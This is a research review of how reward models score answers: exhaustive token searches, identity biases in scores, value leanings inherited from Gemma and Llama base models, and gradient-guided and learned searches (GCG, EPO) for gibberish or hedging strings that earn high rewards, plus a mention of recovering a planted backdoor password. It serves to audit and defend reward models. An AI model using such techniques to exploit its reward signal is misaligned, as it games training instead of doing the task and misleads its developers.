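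Code fragments, slurs and terms for groups of people have the lowest sums. A developer would want a low score for an answer that names an ethnic group as the worst thing ever, but the same terms also score low as answers to the "best" prompt. In GRM-Gemma2-2B, ordinary terms for ethnic, national, religious and sexual groups make up more than half of the twenty tokens with the lowest sums. "Jews" has the lowest sum, and "Africans", "Asians" and "gays" are also near the bottom.

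"Whites" and "Germans" are also on that list, so the low scores are not confined to minorities, at least in this model. Part of the effect may be a general penalty on naming any group of people in answer to such questions. Such a penalty could still do more harm to minorities, if people need to name them more often to discuss how others treat them. But a developer would probably need different data to correct it than to correct a penalty that singles out minorities.

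Christian and colleagues also compared how quickly scores change with sentiment among positive words and among negative words, using a dictionary that rates words from −5 to 5. On the "greatest" prompt, scores rise with sentiment, and in eight of the ten models they rise faster among positive words. The same is true of nine models on the "best" prompt. On the "worst" prompt, negative words score higher, and on average scores change faster among negative words, though only five of the ten models clearly follow this pattern.

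People show something similar. In one experiment, participants choosing between two vacations tended to pick the one with more good features, even if it also had more bad ones. When they had to cancel one of two reservations, they tended to cancel that same vacation because of its bad features. Christian and colleagues worry that asking annotators only which answer is better may produce reward models that distinguish well among good answers but poorly among bad ones. They didn't test this by asking annotators which answer is worse. There may also be a simpler explanation. A careful human judge might spread the scores in the same way, because some pleasant words are excellent answers to the "greatest" prompt and others are mediocre, while "theft" and "murder" are both just wrong.

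### Comparison with human ratings

To compare these scores with how people rank the same answers, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two people, things or concepts from Wikipedia and answer the question "Which do you rank higher?" The site turns the votes into ratings using Elo, a system from chess in which beating a highly rated opponent earns more points than beating a low-rated one. By January 2025 it had about 1.8 million votes from 12,515 users.

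The paper gives the number of items as 7,530 in some places and 7,350 in another. The correct number is probably 7,530, since 1.8 million votes on two items each would then average out to the 479 votes per item that the paper reports.

Christian and colleagues changed the prompt to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and had the same ten models score every item on a fixed list. The items average about two words, and most are longer than one token, so this was a complete search of the list, not of the vocabulary.

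| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Chance that a random pair is in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward models, average | 0.55 | about 78% |
| A reward model and people, average | 0.29 | about 65% |
| The same, for people's top 100 items | 0.19 | about 60% |
| The same, for people's bottom 100 items | 0.08 | about 54% |

The last column is calculated from tau, ignoring ties. The models agree with each other much more than they agree with people. Agreement between people and individual models ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Some of the gap must come from the task, because the site's visitors saw pictures and could vote by personal taste.

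Agreement within any group of a hundred similar items will be lower than over the whole list, since the items are harder to tell apart. But the difference between the top and bottom hundred suggests that reward models reflect people's views about what is very good better than their views about what is very bad. For example, "The Holocaust" was last in the human ranking, and most of the models put it substantially higher. The human ratings may also be less reliable at one end than at the other, because some items had over 3,000 votes and others only six.

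Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first. GRM-Llama3-8B, the model that had ranked the end-of-text marker second, put "Sports bra" first, and RLHFlow's model put "Gödel, Escher, Bach", a 1979 book about minds and mathematics, first. People ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average. The models ranked items to do with nature and technology lower than people did, and feelings and virtues higher. Christian and colleagues suggest that a model that learns only from text may not capture how much people value breathing or electricity.

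The widest gaps between the human and model rankings were for "Human sexual activity", which ranked 45th for people and 5,913th on average for the models, and "Black people", which ranked about 203rd for people and 6,591st for the models. That puts "Black people" in the top 3% of the human ranking and the bottom 13% of the models' ranking.

This result is in one respect stronger evidence than the low score for "blacks". An annotator might reasonably object to "blacks" because it can sound hostile on its own, but "Black people" is the standard respectful term. The size of the gap is less certain. The site's users are volunteers who don't represent any population, and nothing encourages them to vote sincerely. Someone who sees "Black people" next to "Sliced bread" may vote to make a point about human worth rather than to choose the greatest thing ever. The rankings of other groups of people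 would help show how much of the gap is specific to Black people.

### Identity and longer answers

Later studies used complete sentences to look for related biases. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven other reward models score the answer options of American opinion surveys and compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best, especially people from the South with less formal education. Elle also used questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two men probably planted a bomb, when the text says only that one is a Christian and the other a Muslim. The models differed in how often they gave the stereotyped answer the highest score and in which stereotypes their scores reflected.

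Elle's results show that biases about identity also occur with longer answers and in other models. They don't confirm that naming a group lowers the score, because the answers differ in what they claim as well as in whom they mention. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) isolates the wording better by putting a phrase such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of an otherwise identical answer, so any change in the score must come from the phrase. Elle cites this work as showing that reward models have such biases.

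*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) keeps the answer the same and changes the person described in the prompt. It tests Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which is newer than any of the ten models in the token search. Identical answers got systematically higher scores when the prompt described a white person or a man. By itself, this bias may do little to a policy, because the kind of reinforcement learning used in the paper compares answers to the same prompt, and a bonus that every answer receives cancels out. The paper also finds that the reward model gives higher scores to answers tailored to the demographic group in the prompt. This bias doesn't cancel out, so training on those scores teaches a policy to treat the groups differently.

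### What a complete search can establish

The main advantage of scoring every token is that it is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer for a given reward model and prompt, such as "LOVE". The result also doesn't depend on a sampling method or temperature setting, which can change what a language model writes from one test to the next, so anyone who repeats the search with the same reward model should get the same ranking. Because nobody has to choose the candidates, the search can also reveal things nobody thought to look for, such as a high score for a token that only ends the text.

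The method only works for questions that a single word can answer, which leaves out almost everything that developers train policies to do. Christian, Thompson and colleagues later used 54 differently worded prompts and found consistent patterns, so the results don't depend on one phrasing. But all 54 were requests for the best or worst thing in one word, and to save computing time the researchers scored lists of words instead of the whole vocabulary.

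Ranking single tokens also leaves out any word that the vocabulary splits into more than one token, however well it would score. Gemma and Llama split words differently, so a fair comparison between them can use only the roughly 85,500 tokens that are in both vocabularies.

Many other tokens are only pieces of words, but the search scores them as finished answers. The score of a word piece doesn't reliably predict the scores of longer answers that begin with it. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* examines methods that use reward scores to steer a language model one token at a time. It shows that a reward model trained on complete answers is not suited to scoring incomplete ones.

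Longer answers can score higher than the best one-token answer. On the "greatest" prompt, GRM-Gemma2-2B gives "LOVE" 4.6, but Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search to find a three-token answer that scores 9.4.

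## Tracing the top-scoring words to the pretrained model

The top-scoring word is "LOVE" for GRM-Gemma2-2B and "freedom" for GRM-Llama3.2-3B. Both models were trained on the same preference data, so the difference most likely comes from the language models they started from. In the original token search, the choice of base model alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. In a follow-up, Christian and colleagues looked for the source of these differences first in the ten public reward models, then in the language models underneath them, and finally in reward models they trained themselves.

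### Agency and communion

Psychologists often group human values into agency, which is about achieving one's own goals, and communion, which is about relationships with other people. Experts have compiled and validated a dictionary of words for each, including "freedom", "success" and "ability" for agency and "love", "family" and "friendship" for communion. Christian and colleagues had the ten reward models score 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For each model and prompt, they calculated the median rank of the agency words and the median rank of the communion words.

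On the positive prompts, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts, so the differences don't come from words that score high regardless of the prompt.

The difference had a Cohen's *d* between 0.40 and 0.43, where *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The two families overlap a good deal, so if both follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher family exceeds a random member of the lower one only about 61% of the time at a *d* of 0.4.

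The difference is easier to see among the highest-scoring tokens. Christian and colleagues ranked all the tokens that the Llama and Gemma vocabularies share and looked at each model's top ten. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words in the top ten, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Llama-based models favor agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models, since they still had more communion words than agency words in the top ten and ranked the communion words higher on average.

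A second dictionary covers five moral concerns. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words for care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care reversed on the negative prompts. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher on both kinds of prompt, and Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher on both. These differences may have more to do with which words a model scores highly in general than with what it treats as good.

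Comparing ten public models can't show where these patterns come from, because the Gemma-based and Llama-based models also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. Two of the four Gemma-based models are also versions of the same Skywork model.

### The same difference before reward training

Christian and colleagues next examined two language models directly, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each model, they ranked the 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies by their probability as an answer. On the positive prompts, agency nouns ranked higher in Llama and communion nouns ranked higher in Gemma. The negative prompts reversed the pattern. These results held for both the versions tuned to follow instructions and the pretrained versions from before that tuning.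 So the difference existed before anyone turned these models into reward models.

### Two language models as a reward

One can also write the difference between two language models as a reward, and then look for its highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The method goes back to Rafailov and colleagues, who start from the training objective with the KL penalty. For a reward *r* and a base policy π₀, the policy that maximizes this objective is

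$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The formula multiplies the base probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is constant for each prompt, so anyone with the policy from before and after training can work out how the reward ranks the answers to that prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this to train policies on preference pairs without a separate reward model, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

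The calculation works for any two language models that give some probability to the same answers, even if neither is a fine-tuned version of the other. Let *p* be the probability that Gemma gives a token and *q* the probability that Llama gives it. Then log *q* − log *p* is, up to the factor β, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama if training reached the optimum. Researchers call this an implicit reward. It is higher the more likely Llama is to give the token relative to Gemma.

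The tokens with the most extreme log ratios are mostly junk. Nearly all tokens in the vocabulary are ones that neither model would ever give as an answer, and the two models' tiny probabilities for such a token can easily differ by a factor of thousands. Here are two tokens with invented probabilities.

| Token | Gemma's probability *p* | Llama's probability *q* | log *q* − log *p* | Weighted by the average probability |
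|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| "}};" | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

By the raw log ratio, the optimum is the string of punctuation, which Llama would give once in a hundred million answers. Christian and colleagues fix this by multiplying the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{MWLR} = \frac{p+q}{2}\,\big(\log q - \log p\big).$$

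They call the result the mixture-weighted log ratio. For "Freedom" it is 0.225 × 2.08, or 0.47. The punctuation has an average probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so its weighted score is about ten million times smaller than that of "Freedom".

The most extreme log ratio is therefore evidence about behavior only if we also know how likely the token is. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give an example with whole answers. They used preference pairs to train a small language model as an implicit reward model for Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. On new networks, its implicit reward ordered 99.3% of the pairs correctly, but the same model never produced a valid cycle when they had it write them out.

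An answer can have a high implicit reward and still be very unlikely, because the implicit reward depends on how much training has raised the answer's probability relative to its starting point. If training raises it from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹, the log ratio is 6.9, which is high, but the model still gives the answer only once in a billion tries. The same researchers found that implicit rewards depend more on exact wording than ordinary reward models do, and that they were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated answers. A log ratio between two language models is thus only a rough substitute for a reward model built on one of them.

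To check their weighting, Christian and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then compared the copy with the original using eight measures, to see which ranked those ten words at the top. The raw log ratio did not rank all ten at the top, but the mixture-weighted version did. Weighting by the copy's probability alone worked just as well, but the researchers preferred the average of the two models' probabilities because swapping the models then exactly reverses the ranking. The test favors measures weighted by probability, since training had made the ten words very likely.

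### "Freedom" and "Love" in 21 comparisons

Of the 85,517 tokens ranked for the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" has the highest weighted score from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, at 0.50. The marker for bold text has the lowest, at −0.51, followed by "Love" at −0.39. Nobody had picked "Freedom" or "Love" in advance.

The rest of the list is harder to interpret because some of the tokens are probably the beginnings of longer words. "That", "Un" and "Cur" come just below "Freedom", and Llama's top ten also includes "Friend" and "Har". If Llama's vocabulary splits "Friendship" into two tokens and Gemma's doesn't, the models could answer "Friendship" equally often and still differ on "Friend". This problem is less likely to affect "Freedom" and "Love", which are whole words in both vocabularies.

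Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pairing of three Gemma 2 models and seven Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and "Love" was always among the two lowest-scoring tokens. This rules out the possibility that the difference is a quirk of the two small models, though the pairings aren't 21 independent tests, since they involve only ten models and one prompt.

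The gap between the two words also grew with model size, with one exception. In the comparisons with Llama 3.2 3B, the score of "Freedom" rises from 0.50 for the smallest Gemma model to 1.29 for the largest. Llama's probability for "Freedom" is the same in both, so the rise means that the largest Gemma model gives the word a much lower probability than the smallest does. The weighted score can't show whether the largest model leans more strongly toward love or is just more consistent, giving its favorite answer almost every time.

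### Training reward models from different starting points

The comparisons so far show that reward models resemble the language models they started from. To test whether the starting model causes the differences between reward models, Christian and colleagues trained their own from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used the same data, loss and settings for both, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The main runs used about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork. Others used 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback.

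In the Skywork runs, the gap in how the two models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed until about a third of the way through training and then stayed roughly constant. The largest changes in word rankings brought the two models closer together. The Gemma-based model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". "LOVE" rose from outside the Llama-based model's top five tokens at the first checkpoint to second at the last.

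The amount of data mattered, but its source made little difference. Closing most of the gap took about 100,000 preference pairs. That estimate depends heavily on the largest run, and each combination of base model and data amount was trained only once, so it is hard to know how much the result would vary across repeated runs. Still, the Skywork collection, which several leading reward models use, contains fewer pairs than the estimate.

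Two exceptions suggest that 100,000 pairs won't always be enough. The first is a reward model that Christian and colleagues built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It ranked communion words even higher than the Gemma-based model did. Its distance from the Llama-based model didn't shrink during training, and a gap remained after 106,000 pairs. The bias is clearer in the typical ranks of communion words than in the top-scoring tokens. After the Skywork training, the Qwen-based model's highest-scoring token for the greatest thing ever was "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently part of "MERCHANTABILITY", a word used in software license disclaimers.

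The other exception is the pair of GRM models, which still differ strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their developer added a second term to the loss to preserve the network's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues suspect that this term also preserves more of the base model's values, though they didn't train a pair without it to test this. If they are right, the contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom" in these two models is probably larger than it would be with ordinary training.

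Studies of policies suggest why preference data might leave such differences in place. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that widely used preference datasets barely change the values a policy learned earlier from example answers, because the preferred and rejected answers express much the same values. Synthetic data in which the paired answers differed more in values did change the policy's values. The same could apply to reward models. If both answers in a pair are equally communal, the loss does little to change how the network scores communion.

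Balancing the data may not solve the problem either. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 11 copies of a Llama model on survey answers, each with a different mix of typical Democratic and Republican opinions. Further training with DPO on an even mix left the copies close to where they had started. DPO brought a strongly partisan copy back to the middle only when a clear majority of the opinions in the data came from the other side. But a second round of training on example answers removed the leaning with a roughly even mix. Nobody has tried to correct a reward model's agency or communion bias with preference pairs chosen for that purpose.

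### What is known about trained policies

Christian and colleagues write that the bias shows up in the behavior of language models trained on these scores. They infer this from the top-scoring tokens, reasoning that a policy will move toward whatever scores highest. They report no policy trained on any of the reward models, in either the main text or the appendices. The only policy they trained, the authority version of Gemma, learned from example answers.

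Other researchers have trained policies on some of the same ten reward models but did not test for agency or communion. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, trained small Qwen policies on GRM-Llama3-8B and on two of the scores that make up ArmoRM, the RLHFlow model. They wanted to predict the outcome of training on a new reward by combining the log ratios of policies already trained on other rewards. They measured how closely the prediction matched the reward and the probabilities of a policy trained in the usual way.

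In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) address values more directly. They trained a Qwen and a Llama policy, using either DPO or PPO with ArmoRM as the reward model. At regular points during training, they asked each policy what a person would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight its answers gave to being informative and to being kind. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did, and this difference lasted whichever data or method the researchers used. In the PPO runs, the same reward model scored both policies, so the lasting difference must come from the policies' starting points. The experiment can't show how much a bias in the reward model would add.

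A direct test would be to train the same policy twice, once with a Llama-based reward model and once with a Gemma-based one trained on the same data, and then compare what the two trained policies write about freedom and love. One practical obstacle is that it is complicated to combine a policy and a reward model that split text into tokens differently, so Malik and colleagues used only reward models that split text the same way as their policy. PPO also worked worse when the policy and reward model started from different language models, so developers have good reasons to build both from the same one. Both would then start with the same leaning, and if the trained policy favored freedom, it would be hard to tell how much of that came from the reward model.

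## Gradient-guided search for longer high- and low-scoring answers

Researchers usually search for high- and low-scoring answers longer than one token by following the gradient, a list of how fast a network's output would change if each number in its input increased slightly. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers have also compared the results directly with ordinary data.

### Synthetic images and photographs

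Image-recognition networks contain many units that each respond to a particular kind of pattern, from stripes to parts of objects. To see what a unit responds to, a researcher can start with an image of random noise, calculate the gradient of the unit's activation (the strength of its response) with respect to every pixel, adjust the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced this method, called activation maximization, in 2009. The basic version produces noisy images, so later versions add terms that favor natural-looking ones.

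*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such images help people predict the responses of Inception V1, a network trained to recognize objects in photographs. On each trial, participants chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate one part of the network. In two of the three conditions, they also saw nine example images that activated that part strongly and nine that activated it very little. The examples were synthetic in one condition and photographs in the other. The third condition had no example images.

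The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% with photographs. Without examples, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who scored 72% with synthetic examples and 91% with photographs. With only one example image, the scores were about 65% and 73%. Experts on such networks did no better than lay people.

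The synthetic images were informative, but strongly activating photographs were more so. The test may favor photographs, because the two new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are mainly meant to help people understand how networks respond to natural input. That is reasonable, but the test didn't measure how well people would predict responses to unnatural input, where synthetic images might help more. The new photographs also came from the two ends of the activation range, so the task was easier than predicting typical responses.

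Some of the same researchers later found a likely reason for the gap. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared how Inception V1 processes photographs of a class, such as cats, with how it processes the synthetic image for that class. In the first two thirds of the network's layers, activations for the synthetic cat image differed from those for cat photographs about as much as activations for photographs of unrelated objects did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

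They also proved that knowing a function's extremes helps very little in predicting its other values. If someone knows only which inputs give a network its highest and lowest outputs, and what those outputs are, no method of predicting its other outputs can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint between the two. By the same reasoning, two reward models could share an optimum and a pessimum, with the same scores for both, and rank all other answers differently.

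### Estimating the effect of a token swap

Tokens are discrete, so they can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixels can. But the network represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that can vary continuously. One could optimize the embeddings and then replace each with the nearest real token, but *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) notes that the replacement can lose most of the gain.

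*HotFlip* (2017) uses gradients to choose between real tokens instead. Let *v* be the token now in some position, *w* a possible replacement, *e* their embeddings and *g* the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding in that position. The estimated gain from the swap is the dot product

$$r(\text{after}) - r(\text{before}) \approx (e_w - e_v)\cdot g.$$

The gradient estimate treats the score as linear. It multiplies the distance moved in each direction by the slope in that direction, then adds the results. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that this is faster than exact scoring because one backward pass through the network gives the estimates for all swaps, while exact scores require a separate forward pass for each. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a twenty-token answer has about 2.6 million possible single-token swaps.

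In a made-up example, embeddings have only two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the score is *a*² + 4*b* − *b*². The current token is "nice", with embedding (1, 0) and a score of 1. The gradient there is (2, 4).

| Replacement | Embedding | Change in embedding | Estimated gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ";;" | (1, 5) | (0, 5) | 20 | −5 |
| "joy" | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | 10 | 7 |
| "love" | (−3, 1) | (−4, 1) | −4 | 11 |

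The estimate ranks the three replacements in the reverse of their true order. The score rises steeply with *b* at first, but it peaks at *b* = 2 and then falls, and ";;" lies past the peak. "Love" is so far in the other direction that the slope at "nice" doesn't predict its score. Estimates are reliable for small changes in the embedding, but swapping one token for another is often a large change.

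Real estimates are better than this but still rough. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), a paper on attacks on document search, reports that the swap with the best estimate was actually the best 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time.

### The search loop

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) therefore uses the estimates only to decide which swaps to test. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to find strings that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. Applied to a reward model, it works like this:

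1. Start with a prompt and any answer, and calculate the gradient of the score at every position in the answer.
2. For each position, list the tokens with the best estimated gains, often several hundred.
3. Make a batch of candidate answers, each of which differs from the current answer by one swap chosen at random from these lists.
4. Run the reward model on every candidate to get its exact score.
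5. Keep the best candidate and go back to step 1.

Reversing the sign of the score turns this into a search for low scores. If the list in the example above had room for two tokens, the search would test ";;" and "joy" and keep "joy", because ";;" lowers the score. The exact scores in step 4 correct overestimates like the one for ";;", but they can't correct underestimates like the one for "love", because the search never tests that token.

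*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured how much the gradient helps in finding text that activates particular features inside Gemma 2 2B. Among the swaps that GCG tested, those with the best gradient estimates were not much more likely than the others to be improvements, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Replacements drawn from the language model's own predictions included many good swaps that the gradient had ranked near the bottom, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

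### Results for one reward model

Christian and colleagues adapted GCG to find answers that raise or lower the score given by GRM-Gemma2-2B. They replaced the original objective, getting a particular reply from a chatbot, with a squared-error loss on the reward. They also added changes from a later version, Faster-GCG, because the original tends to return to strings it has already tried when they are only two to five tokens long.

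On the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "LOVE" scores 4.6 by itself and 9.0 with a bold-text marker on each side. The best three-token answer found, a bold marker followed by "LIFE" and a period, scores 9.4. So punctuation and formatting add about as much to the score as the word itself. This effect may come from the pretrained model, since Gemma 2 2B is also more likely than Llama 3.2 3B to begin its answer to this question with a bold marker. It may also come from preference data in which annotators favored formatted answers.

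To search for longer answers, the researchers removed "in one word" from the prompts. The table shows six of these searches, with the strings described or partly quoted.

| Question | Goal | Starting string | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | High | A row of x's | Praise for "authentic Love", ending "Cheers friend!" | 9.7 |
| Best thing ever | High | Sentences calling the question subjective | "no universal best thing ever", then congratulations and "bespoke bliss" | 9.3 |
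| Best thing ever | Low | Twelve top-scoring words, such as "LOVE" and "sonder" | Code fragments and symbols | −16.3 |
| Best thing ever | Low | A row of x's | Code fragments and symbols | −17.0 |
| Worst thing ever | High | A row of x's | "Never measurable, debated", ending "This famous response WINS!" | 7.5 |
| Worst thing ever | Low | A row of x's | Code fragments and symbols | −15.8 |

The high-scoring strings are ungrammatical, but they recognizably praise love, call the question subjective, or congratulate the reader. Emoji are also common in the top answers. The low-scoring strings are mostly fragments of code, though some of the short ones also contain references to sexual violence or the word "Jews", which also ranked very low in the one-token search. That word appears next to a code fragment among the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" prompt.

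The starting string affected the highest-scoring answers more than the lowest-scoring ones. On the question about the best thing ever, starting from sentences about subjectivity led to an answer about subjectivity, and starting from x's led to praise for love. The lowest-scoring strings were code whether the search began with x's or with the reward model's highest-scoring words. On the "worst" question, even the search that began with x's arrived at hedging. That is stronger evidence that the reward model scores hedging highly than the result of the search that began with a hedge.

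Christian and colleagues observe that the top scores for "worst" are lower than those for "best". This difference may not mean much, since scores on different prompts can't be compared. For the same reason, the scores of 9.4 and 9.7 don't show that longer answers gained only 0.3 points.

These are a few searches on one small reward model, and the results don't include scores for the starting sentences or for a well-written answer, so they can't show how far the strings outscore ordinary answers. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which used a search based on reinforcement learning, suggests that the gap can be large.

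### What a search by single swaps can miss

GCG usually stops at a local optimum, an answer that none of the swaps it tries can improve. Much better answers may exist, but reaching them may require changing several tokens at once. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a word that takes up two tokens. Replacing either one alone may make the text worse, even if replacing both would improve it.

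In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a secret password, then searched for the password. GCG recovered a one-token password in 2.5% of attempts, and a related method did so in 5.1%. Neither recovered a password of two or three tokens, because changing one token gives no sign of progress until the others are in place. A search could miss a flaw in a reward model in the same way if a phrase earned a large bonus but half of it earned nothing.

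The results of a search also depend on luck. Thompson and colleagues ran their own version of the search 60 times from random starting strings, trying to activate a single unit in a language model. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated searches from the same starting string, the results typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation seen in natural text. Starting from text written by a language model beat starting from random tokens in 62% of cases.

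If a search finds no flaw, the reward model may be sound or the search may have missed one by chance, so a developer should at least repeat the search from many starting strings.

GCG also never adds or removes tokens, so a search that starts with twenty tokens can return only twenty-token answers. Some later methods can insert and delete tokens. GCG optimizes only the score, so nothing in the search keeps the text readable. A policy is very unlikely to write unreadable strings, but developers can still use them as training data, as *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) does with gradient-guided swaps.

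### Adding a fluency term

Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text. For a string *t* of *n* tokens, their search maximizes

$$f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1}),$$

where *f* is the quantity of interest, such as the activation of a unit, and *p* is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The average of the negative logarithms is the cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. The weight λ sets how much fluency matters.

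This formula closely resembles the objective used to train policies. If *f* is a reward model's score and *p* comes from the base policy, given the prompt, the formula equals the reward minus the KL penalty for a policy that always gives the answer *t*, with β = λ/*n*. In the bread example, where β was 0.1 and the gibberish had twenty tokens, λ would be 2. A fluency term can thus steer a search toward the kind of answer that the KL penalty permits. However, the fluency term is an average per token, so at a fixed λ, it restrains long answers less than the KL penalty does.

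The best value of λ is hard to know in advance, so the method, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), runs with eight values at once and keeps the best string for each. In one experiment, EPO searched for text that the language model Pythia-12B would continue with "grand". The table shows three of the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, and about 120 is within the range of ordinary text of this length.

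| Text | Perplexity | Probability of "grand" compared with the likeliest other token |
|---|---|---|
| "Community Center and Northwinds ISD, speaks during the" | 47 | 0.1 times |
| "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its" | 115 | 32 times |
| "Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its" | 1,481 | 130 times |

The second text already makes "grand" by far the most likely continuation, presumably because shops have grand openings. Increasing the text's perplexity thirteenfold raises the advantage only fourfold. At least in this example, most of the effect didn't require very strange text.

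A constrained search can find more extreme text than a scan of natural text if the constraint is loose enough. Thompson and colleagues chose 350 random directions in Pythia's internal state and looked for text that pushed the state as far as possible along each one. Without a fluency limit, EPO found more extreme text than a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text did. With a limit of 6 nats of cross-entropy per token, the scan found slightly more extreme text than EPO.

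Graham and colleagues got a different result for 205 features of two language models. With EPO, they activated about 95% of these features more strongly than the best natural examples did. But they allowed a cross-entropy of up to 9 nats per token (a perplexity of about 8,100), while the text that Thompson and colleagues sampled averaged 3.7 nats with a standard deviation of 1.1. This looser limit probably explains much of the difference, though the comparison is rough because the two studies measured cross-entropy with different models.

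Graham and colleagues also made two improved versions of EPO. One regularly asks GPT-4o for new variants of the best strings, and the other keeps the most effective tokens and has a second language model rewrite the rest. Both can change many tokens at once, which helps them escape local optima. The second version beat plain EPO on 60% of the features.

A fluency term doesn't guarantee sensible text, however. In one test, EPO had to rewrite a sentence in a story about a healthcare plan so that the next word would be "rash", in the sense of hasty. It produced a jumble containing "shingles" and "fever", which made "rash" more likely, but in its medical sense. The search met its goal, but the researchers learned nothing about the meaning they had intended.

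Fluency may also be unnecessary when the aim is to learn what a network responds to. Cardoso and colleagues added a similar penalty to GCG and found that larger penalties gave weaker activations. Three people rated how clearly the strings revealed the pattern behind each feature, and the penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. Strings with higher activations were usually easier to interpret, whether or not they were fluent. But a search for answers that a policy might actually give also needs to consider how probable the text is.

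None of these three studies searched a reward model, although Thompson and colleagues say that EPO works for any objective with a gradient. The language model that measures fluency would have to use the same tokenizer as the reward model, so the base policy could measure fluency if it and the reward model started from the same language model. Bukharin and colleagues train a language model to write the answers instead of swapping tokens.

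## Training a language model to find bad answers with high scores

A search by token swaps works on one answer at a time, in small steps, and never changes the answer's length. A language model trained to find high scores writes a whole new answer on every attempt, and what it learns on one prompt carries over to others. This makes some of the reward model's faults much easier to find. Suppose the reward model overrates answers that have no punctuation. A long answer may contain fifty commas and periods, and swapping out any one of them may hardly change the score. The language model only has to sample a few answers with unusually little punctuation, and training will then make such answers more likely on every prompt.

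Token swaps can still raise a bad answer's score above a better one's if the search is long enough. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, gradient-guided swaps lifted a rejected answer above the preferred one in 95% of attempts against an ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters. But the search took 94 steps on average and scored 256 candidates at each step, or about 24,000 scores per answer, and each new answer needs its own search. Training a policy takes a lot of computation at first, but the trained policy needs very little for each new prompt because it can attack the prompt just by answering it.

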